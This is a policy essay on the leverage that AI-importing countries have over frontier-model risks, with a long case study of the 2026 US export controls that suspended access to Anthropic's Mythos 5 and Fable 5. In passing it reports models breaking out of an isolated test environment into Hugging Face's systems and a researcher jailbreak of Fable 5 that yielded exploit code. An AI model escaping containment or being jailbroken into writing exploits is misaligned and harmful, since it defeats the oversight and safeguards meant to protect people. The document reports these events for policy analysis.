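# What influence countries that only buy advanced AI have over its risks

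## Who controls advanced AI, and how to judge a buyer's influence

Most countries import their advanced artificial intelligence. Companies in the United States and China train nearly all of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier models. Customers elsewhere use them over the internet or, for some models, download a copy. The worst danger from these systems, usually called catastrophic risk, is mass harm from AI-aided weapons, large cyberattacks, or a loss of human control over the AI itself. Such harm would not stop at the borders of the two countries that make the systems, so countries that only buy AI face the risk too, but they have little say in how developers train, test and release their models.

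A country that only buys advanced AI has some say over its risks, because developers want its money and may want other things from it too. Leverage is the ability to change another party's decision by giving or withholding something that party wants. Judging how much leverage a buying country has therefore requires first knowing whose decision it would have to change. Tracing the supply chain behind a single chatbot question mostly answers this.

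### The supply chain behind one request

Suppose a hospital clerk in Nairobi asks a chatbot to summarise a file. The hospital's software sends the text to an application programming interface (API), the entry point through which outside programs use a model. The model stays on the provider's computers, and the hospital receives only the answer. The API may belong to the model's developer or to a cloud company that resells the model, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

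Developers come next, and American and Chinese companies have developed virtually all of the world's top-ranked models, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the overview of an index of national AI projects by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, which collects data on AI, estimates how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025. Epoch measures this in "H100-equivalents", which its *AI Chip Sales* defines as a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. OpenAI had about 1.7 million of these units, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges are wide, with DeepMind's running from 1.0 to 2.5 million.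 All five developers belong to American companies. Their main rivals, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, are Chinese.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware that runs their models and rent the rest from data-centre owners such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter. Chinese companies held just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), though that figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad.

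A more widely circulated figure, from CNAS, puts 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI in the United States and China. CNAS took it from Epoch AI, which placed about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States and 15 percent in China as of May 2025. (GPUs are the chips that do most AI work, and a cluster is a large group of them wired together.) The figure is therefore well over a year old, includes clusters that do no AI work, and describes where the machines are rather than who owns them. Epoch AI's database, *GPU Clusters*, covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of global cluster performance. Epoch thought the sample was broadly representative, but has since retired the database.

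Later writers have overstated what the number shows. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a paper by two University of Surrey academics on states that depend on foreign AI, cites the CNAS index for the claim that the two countries "control" about 90 percent, but the underlying data do not measure control. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, separately reports that American and Chinese companies operate "more than 90 percent" of data centres for other organisations' AI work. It also counts 32 countries that host such centres and more than 150 that host none.

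A government can make rules for chips in its territory and for chips its companies own, so two governments can have power over the same chips. A hall of American-owned chips in Abu Dhabi, for example, counts toward the Emirates by location and toward the United States by ownership. By ownership, the five American companies and all Chinese firms together hold a little over three-quarters of the world total, not counting smaller American owners. I think "90 percent" is a fair but rough description of where the machines were in 2025.

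Fewer companies control the earlier stages of the supply chain. Nvidia supplied about 65.5 percent of the AI computing power that five large chip designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google supplied about 22 percent, AMD and Amazon about 5 percent each, and China's Huawei 3 percent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* cites an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung are the leading makers of that memory.

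Nvidia has no chip factories and relies on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which took 72.5 percent of contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts Samsung at 5.9 percent and China's SMIC at 5.4 percent. These shares include chips for phones and laptops, so TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips is almost certainly higher. TSMC prints its finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes.

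Kenya's government has authority over the first step, the hospital's use of the software. Every later step lies under some other government's law.

### Who can refuse, and who can only ask

Control over this chain takes three forms: rules on deployment (when a model comes into use and with what safeguards), control of chip supply, and control of model access.

| Kind of control | Who can refuse alone | What a buying country decides alone |
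|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The developer; the government of its home country | Whether anyone may sell or use the model on its territory |
| Chip supply | The United States; the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea for what their own firms make | Whether to buy chips and host data centres |
| Model access | The developer; its home government; a cloud company, for the models it resells | Which models its public bodies use; how to use any open-weight model it has already downloaded |

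The table lists refusals because a refusal needs only one party. Supplying a model needs the consent of everyone along the chain.

The developer makes the first decision about deploying a model. Large developers publish safety policies that say which dangers they test for and what safeguards they will add, but each company writes its own policy and can change it. In the United States, a federal executive order of June 2026 created a standing process for government review of frontier models before release, as Woodward and Rogoyski report. California's Senate Bill 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and imposes duties related to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment before a company offers the public a service that could sway opinion, but exempt research that stays inside an organisation.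 The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of the largest models on its market, wherever those providers are based.

Chip supply appears to be the most American-controlled of the three, because Washington has restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022 and applies some of its rules to foreign goods made with American technology. But the United States cannot make a frontier chip without Dutch machines and, for now, Taiwanese factories. CNAS concludes that no country, including the United States, can fully control the inputs to frontier AI. For a buyer, building a national data centre changes the kind of dependence more than the amount. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45 percent of the government-backed infrastructure projects in the CNAS index, and four-fifths of the projects that disclose a foreign partner involve an American company.

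Access to advanced models used to be a commercial matter between a developer and its customers, but in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before any foreigner used its two most advanced models. China could restrict its own firms' future models in the same way. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download their trained parameters and run them without the developer's consent. Nobody can recall a downloaded copy, although the developer can decline to publish the next version.

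Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, a commentary by an associate fellow at the think tank Chatham House, argues that private companies have overtaken states as the main actors in great-power competition, and that middle-sized countries are pressing for seats at a table where the companies already sit. The June order counts against the strong form of that claim, because Anthropic stopped serving its foreign customers despite strong commercial reasons to continue. A buying country may therefore need to persuade both a company and the government with authority over it.

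### Consumer nations and middle powers

From here on, "consumer nation" means a country that hosts no frontier developer and supplies nothing irreplaceable to the chip supply chain. Such a country is mainly a customer for AI. Kenya, Australia and Italy are examples. Taiwan and the Netherlands also host no frontier developer, but they are not consumer nations because developers cannot do without TSMC in Taiwan or ASML in the Netherlands.

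Two papers from August 2026 divide countries differently. Woodward and Rogoyski separate "producer states", in practice the United States and China, from "dependent states", meaning everyone else "to varying degrees". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, by Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), uses a narrower category, the "AI middle power". Such a jurisdiction hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate the creation of a model, but its market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how others deploy the model. The paper uses California's 10^26 computing threshold to define a frontier developer. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but both companies' estimated computing power is below the threshold.

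Both definitions suit their purposes. Woodward and Rogoyski ask who could lose access, and Schwab and colleagues ask who must regulate models built abroad. But neither definition separates customers from suppliers. The list of twenty jurisdictions runs from Kenya and Peru to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. A government that could hold up the production of Nvidia's chips has a very different bargaining position from one that could cancel some subscriptions. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) come closer to the distinction that matters for leverage. They separate middle powers that are deeply embedded in the frontier supply chain from those that are mainly exposed to its effects. They judge a position at a supply-chain chokepoint valuable in almost every future they consider, and most valuable where AI most threatens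 a middle power's standing.

Some countries are hard to classify. ASML's machines depend on mirrors from the German firm Zeiss, so Germany is not only a customer. Google DeepMind has its head office in London, but its parent company is American, and Schwab and colleagues count Britain among the middle powers. An input that is irreplaceable now may not be in ten years, since a rival supplier might appear. Here, an input counts as irreplaceable if the developers could not manage without it for the length of a dispute.

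### Trade dependence and chokepoints

Economists and political scientists worked out how trade creates political power long before frontier models existed. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two effects. The supply effect is that imports strengthen a country directly by giving it goods it needs. The influence effect is that a country gains power over its trading partner because the country could stop trading. That power is greater the more the partner gains from the trade, and the longer and more painful it would be for the partner to find other buyers or sellers.

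Hirschman's main example was Germany's trade with the smaller states of south-eastern Europe in the 1930s. By 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for one or two percent of Germany's. Both countries benefited, and Bulgaria benefited so much that it could not risk losing the trade. A country that provides one percent of a developer's revenue, and whose banks and hospitals all run on that developer's model, is in roughly the position Bulgaria was in.

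Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman moved the argument from pairs of countries to networks in "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019). They argued that global networks tend to have hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can use it to cut off an adversary (the "chokepoint effect") or to watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). Their examples were the messaging system banks use for international payments and the internet's infrastructure. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that frontier AI now fits this pattern, with a handful of products and the clouds that serve them as the hub.

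Surveillance also matters for safety, although the chokepoint effect gets most of the attention. Newman recounts that Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 described an operation that used the company's Claude model against a government agency in Southeast Asia to extract civilian records. Anthropic, an American company, could see the misuse in its own systems, but the target's government had no comparable view of the model's traffic. A country in that position depends on the developer or the US government for warnings.

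The theory also predicts that coercion drives the weaker side to look for a way out of its dependence, and that repeated coercion speeds up the search. Woodward and Rogoyski give satellite navigation as an example. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and that possibility alone led Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

### When a developer gives in

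Hirschman, Farrell and Newman explain who can hurt whom, but not whether a threat will change a particular decision or whether that change would make anyone safer. A simple test covers both questions.

Start with the developer. It will yield to a demand if compliance costs less than the profit at stake multiplied by the chance that the country carries out its threat. Write C for the cost of compliance, R for the developer's yearly revenue, s for the country's share of that revenue, m for the profit margin on those sales and p for the chance of exclusion as the developer sees it. The developer complies if

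C < p × m × s × R.

In a hypothetical example, a developer has annual revenue of $60 billion, and one country provides 1 percent of that, or $600 million. At a 40 percent margin, the developer makes $240 million a year in profit there. The country demands independent testing that would cost the developer $20 million a year. If the developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the country will shut it out for refusing, its expected loss from refusing is $48 million a year, so it pays for the testing. It would pay at any chance of exclusion above about 8 percent.

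Now suppose the same country demands that the developer hold back a new model, and the delay would cost one week's worldwide profit, about $460 million. The developer would refuse even if it were certain to be excluded from the country's market, because that market is worth only $240 million a year to it. If the chance of exclusion were 20 percent, a country would need to provide nearly 10 percent of the developer's revenue to win the delay.

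An exclusion that lasts three years triples the stake. Scarce computing power shrinks it, because a developer that cannot serve everyone can sell the freed capacity to customers elsewhere. TrendForce reports that TSMC's production lines for advanced AI chips are fully booked. Compliance also costs little if the developer can confine it to one market, and Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether it can. One side holds that a developer can sell an identical model everywhere and change only the paperwork, so strict rules in one place need not spread. The other holds that serious safety measures alter the model itself, and that building a separate version for each market costs more than meeting the strictest standard everywhere. If the second side is right, a substantive demand costs more to meet but also protects people in other countries.

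The chance of exclusion depends on whether the country's threat is credible, and a threat is credible only if the country would gain more than it loses by carrying it out. Woodward and Rogoyski write that when a state lacks frontier models, its firms fall behind competitors abroad and its defenders lose tools against attackers who may still have theirs. If the country's users in the invented example get $1.5 billion of value a year from the models they pay $600 million for, exclusion would cost them $900 million a year, nearly four times what it would cost the developer. If a substitute at the same price gave them $1.3 billion of value, the loss would fall to $200 million, and the threat would be much easier to believe. A buyer's outside option, meaning what it can fall back on if talks fail, may matter more than the size of its market.

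The formula also assumes that a company is making the decision. A government weighs other things, such as security, alliances and domestic politics. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the developers' growing foreign revenue should discourage cutting off foreign users, but that the June 2026 order overrode that interest. A buyer making a demand of Washington or Beijing therefore has to put at stake something those governments value, and lost subscriptions are unlikely to be enough.

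Even a successful demand from a buyer may miss the danger, because some risks arise before a model is sold, during training or internal deployment (the developer's own use of the model inside the company). According to Epoch AI, about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to research and development rather than serving users. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of what it believed was an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski treat the episode as a failure of containment and cite expert comment that existing regulation does not reach this kind of internal use. That comment slightly overstates the gap, since California's law requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, though it gives no one the power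 to forbid that use.

The gap is wider outside the producer states. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions in their twenty jurisdictions are in binding law, and that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Most duties fall on businesses that deploy AI or public bodies that buy it. Schwab and colleagues also set out the case made by Anton Leicht, a critic of middle-power regulation. He thinks such countries should work on deployment and public purchasing, because trying to constrain frontier development from outside always had marginal effect and has become counterproductive.

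Shutting a model out protects a country from accidents and misuse at home, but not from a cyberattack launched with the same model from abroad. The threat to shut a model out is therefore least credible for risks that cross borders, because carrying it out would protect the country least.

In the invented example of the $20 million test, much depends on how the country words its demand. If the duty applies when the product goes on sale, the developer can train the model, use it internally for months and test it at the end. If the country instead allows the sale only with proof that independent testers examined the model before its first internal use, the demand also covers that earlier stage. The testers' fee might be the same in both cases, but the waiting time would differ, and at $460 million a week the developer would resist even a short pause.

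## Claude Mythos and Fable: access decided by a company, then by Washington

In the examples so far, a buyer threatens to shut out a developer. In 2026, however, first Anthropic and then the US government decided which foreigners could use the strongest AI models for finding security flaws in software, and the buying countries had to accept their decisions.

### How Anthropic chose its partners

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to sell it to the public. According to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026), the company thought the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that a public release would endanger critical infrastructure. Anthropic instead gave it to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.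 The early partners listed in Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026) include Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation, which are all based in the United States.

The White House had a say even at this stage. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) reports that by the end of April Anthropic had proposed adding about 70 organisations, for a total of around 120, and that the administration objected on security grounds. Officials reportedly also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve so many users. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied this and said it was discussing with the government which organisations to add.

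The expansion went ahead on 2 June and was larger than the April plan. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations based in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of work with existing partners, the security industry and the US government. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By then, the first 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

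Anthropic did not name the countries. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations* repeats a list that the Financial Times obtained from one unnamed person: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. NATO, ENISA (the European Union's cybersecurity agency) and the Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix also received access.

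That list includes no country from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or Southeast Asia, though it may be incomplete, since Anthropic spoke of "more than" 15 countries. Most of the fifteen are US allies, and Anthropic's 100-million-person criterion favours companies whose software is used worldwide. A role in the chip supply chain does not explain the selection, because Taiwan is missing while Australia and Italy, which are mainly customers, are included. The hospital in Nairobi would benefit only indirectly, if its software suppliers took part and sent it the fixes.

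The EU got further than most by asking for access. An EU agency got it after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). But Anthropic made the decision and then told the European Commission over a weekend, according to people familiar with the talks, cited in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

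### Eighteen days without the models

Also on 2 June, President Trump issued an executive order on frontier AI and security. It sets out a voluntary process in which developers let the government test their most capable models for up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. An earlier version reportedly had a 90-day testing period, which the administration shortened after lobbying, according to Chatham House. The order expressly disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (Spencer Fane, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026). It gave security officials 60 days to design a classified way of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models".

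On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Claude Fable 5, the same model with much stronger safeguards, went on general sale. But only a week earlier, on 2 June, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards good enough for a public release at this level. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had moved from a handful of users to the public, in under three months.

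At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving either model to any foreign national without a licence. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Spencer Fane says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

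| Date in 2026 | Decision | Customers with access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce demands licences for all foreign nationals; Anthropic shuts both models down | Nobody |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts certain "trusted partners" from the Mythos 5 licence | Mythos 5: selected US organisations. Fable 5: nobody |
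| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the licence requirement for both models | No change until the next day |
| 1 July | Anthropic switches Fable 5 back on | Fable 5: the public worldwide. Mythos 5: US organisations, with foreign partners still under discussion |

The 1 July entry matters most to a foreign buyer. Although Washington had dropped its legal demand, Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with the government before giving Mythos 5 to more Glasswing partners, at home and abroad.

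OpenAI accepted a similar limit without any published order. On 26 June it announced its GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, and at the government's request gave them first to a small group of partners whose participation it had reported to the government. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" towards wider release within weeks, but Winter-Levy and colleagues write that the government "barred" the public release and later lifted the restriction. OpenAI had good reason to treat a request much like an order after what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

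### How using a model became an export

Export controls require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology go to foreigners. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department the power to impose these controls, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies them through the Export Administration Regulations. Normally an exporter checks public rules to see whether its product needs a licence and, if so, applies for one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review the application.

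In an "is-informed" letter, BIS privately tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had gone through no interagency review (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that such letters need no formal sign-off from the other three departments, which means one department can cut off the world's access to a model in an afternoon.

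Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

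Both grounds drew objections. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that section 4817 requires before the department names a technology as "emerging". On section 744.22(b), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives the fear of foreign military intelligence some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for responding to that fear with a licence requirement for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

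A more fundamental problem was that export controls apply to a particular item, and Lutnick's letter did not make clear what that item was. BIS had previously treated a model's weights (its trained parameters) or source code as the thing it might control, as in the 2025 rule on chips and model weights. The letter appeared to treat the model itself as controlled "technology". The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other product, and the letter did not say which product that was.

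The weights weren't transferred either, since foreign customers only used Fable 5 over the internet. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export if they receive no source code or technology. Cloud companies built their businesses on that advice, and the opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026. Congress was meanwhile considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked that power.

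The order also applied to foreigners in the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in Seattle counts as exporting it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that the licence requirement could extend to automated systems. For example, a firm might need a licence if its internal software passed a Canadian employee's request to Fable 5, even if no one noticed.

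Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5, and on 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington to have the order struck down. It argued, among other things, that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its law firm, Spencer Fane. No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful, so Commerce remains free to use the same legal theory again.

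### The argument over the danger

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, according to a Reuters report carried in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He gave no details. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards with unusual prompts. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

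Anthropic did not deny the jailbreak, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the flaws found through it minor and previously known. The company later reported that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. It also said that nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole range of dangerous abilities. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter that also called the threat overstated.

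Anthropic made these comparisons itself, and it had a great deal of money at stake. But the government has offered little against them. At the July hearing, Kessler said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department. S&P Global's account of the hearing includes no findings from that evaluation. Officials may also have had a reason they didn't disclose. One report, from a single source, claimed that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, and Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company.

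Joseph Hoefer, a government-relations strategist, identifies the underlying disagreement in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026). Anthropic was asking whether Fable 5 added anything to what an attacker could already do with other tools. If it did not, withholding it achieved nothing. A government may instead ask only whether a model has a dangerous ability, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. Hoefer thinks this stricter view deserves more respect than its critics give it. It would also mean more cut-offs for buying countries, because it would cover nearly every frontier model and is much easier for officials to apply, since they need not know what every rival model can do.

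Foreign testers had already done some of the work that Washington said it cared about. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was among the groups that spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the model launched. Britain still lost access on 12 June, along with everybody else.

### What ended the controls

Foreign governments mostly held talks. Leaders of the G7 group of large democracies discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The attraction was better cyber defence against rivals such as China. Chatham House describes G7 attempts to negotiate such a scheme but reports no agreement. Neither account mentions a government threatening to withhold anything from the United States, although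 at least the Netherlands and South Korea had something to withhold.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, may have kept Mythos Preview and lost only the prospect of using Mythos 5. Chatham House writes that the EU gained access to Mythos in early June and lost it days later. But the Glasswing expansion concerned Mythos Preview, while Lutnick named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in his letter, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected.

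Whatever the allies said in private, American organizations regained access first. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain partners to use Mythos 5, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). All of those partners were American. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use the model again, so a French engineer at one of these partners could have access while the French government did not.

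Lutnick's stated reasons concerned Anthropic. In the June letters he credited the company with "significant progress" and listed three commitments: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the technique in the Amazon report in over 99 percent of cases, but also refused harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

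However, Anthropic says CAISI reached that judgement about both the old safeguards and the new ones. If the old ones were already that strong, the new classifier cannot fully explain the reversal. The wider commitments probably mattered more. Anthropic promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, a share of its computing power for government research, and its reports on attackers before publication. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but the company described other parts as new.

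Domestic pressure may have helped as well. The House members had asked for answers by 26 June, Legion had sued three days before that, and American companies had lost the models too. Diplomatic pressure would not necessarily appear in a letter to a company, so nobody can rule it out. But access returned to Americans first, the public next, and foreign users of Mythos 5 last, which is not the order one would expect if allied governments had driven the outcome.

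Eighteen days of exclusion thus got Washington the kind of pre-release testing that the invented country in the previous section had to use its whole market to obtain. Washington did not have to be a large customer, because it could stop Anthropic from serving every other customer. But its demand covered only part of the danger, because Anthropic promised testing before "broad release" and could still use a model internally for months first. The June order had not stopped internal use either, since it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models but not its American ones.

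Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that the shutdown led foreign governments and businesses to see American AI as a risk, and pushed them towards models they can download and keep. This harm to the United States is real, but it is slow and falls on future sales. It probably didn't worry Commerce much in late June, when officials were thinking about hackers.

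### Access after the controls

The habit of asking Washington first outlasted the controls. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane, which had represented Legion, notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. When a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

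*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Washington was also deciding which NATO members could use models like Mythos, and that the argument over this at the alliance's July summit in Ankara stayed outside the formal sessions. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers attacked its strategy as "ad-hoc". The title of The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggests that even American companies found the rules for becoming a trusted partner unclear.

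The United States now has something like a standing review, but it rests on a voluntary order, private agreements and the precedent of what happened in June. In October, Trump's new AI task force added a firmer requirement when it said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

Anthropic now releases its models in two tiers. When it updated them on 1 September, it put Fable 5.1 on general sale and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2, is also on general sale, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* shows. Ordinary foreign customers can therefore buy very capable models again, but the strongest hacking tools, which a national cyber agency would most want for defence, are still available only by invitation.

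Britain has come closest to an assurance. Trump's administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the AI Security Institute before release. It reversed that request in October, according to a Telegraph story relayed by Reuters in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The reversal lets the institute test models early but does not guarantee that British hospitals or banks can keep using them. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). On 28 October, Winter-Levy and colleagues still described tiered access for allies as something governments might lobby for.

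### Whether an access guarantee could bind

Woodward and Rogoyski put negotiated access guarantees first in their proposed strategy for countries that depend on foreign AI. Whether such a guarantee would have held in June depends on who gave it.

A contract with the developer would not have preserved a buyer's access. Legion told the court that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, but it lost the model within hours like everyone else, because it would have been a crime for Anthropic to keep providing it. A contract can still decide who bears the financial loss. Spencer Fane advises customers to seek terms that require warning of government action, lower fees during a shutdown, and help moving to another model, and that let them leave if the shutdown drags on. Many existing contracts had no suitable remedy for the June shutdown, because eighteen days is too long for the small credits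 that cover a technical outage and too short to justify ending the deal. A government that buys AI for its hospitals should want all these terms, which would get it some money back and perhaps a working substitute, but would not restore its access to the model.

A promise from the US government would be worth more, but an assurance from American diplomats would not legally prevent Commerce from sending an is-informed letter, which it can do without the agreement of the State or Defense departments. A published exemption for named countries in the export regulations would be more secure, because Commerce could not remove it quietly and companies could rely on it without asking. The exemption would also need to rule out is-informed letters, or Commerce could send another one.

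A treaty would be stronger still in international law, but Washington is unlikely to sign one on access without an exception for national security. Trade agreements commonly include such an exception, and national security is the reason Lutnick gave. A ruling would probably also come too late, because arbitrators usually take months or years to decide a case and the June episode was over in less than three weeks. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have models of Mythos's class within six to twelve months, so a guarantee that names particular models could be out of date before anyone ratified it.

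The remaining reason for Washington to keep a promise of access is that breaking it would hurt the United States. Winter-Levy and colleagues suggest that some countries could secure access through their position in the AI supply chain, or through another form of dependence that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off. The Netherlands could make its cooperation on chipmaking machines conditional on continued access, and South Korea could do the same with memory chips, but Australia and Kenya have no such input to offer.

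A country could also ask only for equal treatment rather than guaranteed access, and that might be wiser. If someone found a universal jailbreak for a model like Mythos, every government would want the developer to be able to switch it off at once, and an unconditional guarantee would get in the way. Under a promise of equal treatment, Washington could still withdraw a dangerous model, but it could not restore the model to American power companies while leaving out Australian ones that met the same security requirements. Such a promise would not have prevented the shutdown of 12 June, but on 26 June it would have let ENISA and the foreign Glasswing partners ask for Mythos 5 on the same terms as the Americans.

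## US chip export rules: what buying countries were offered

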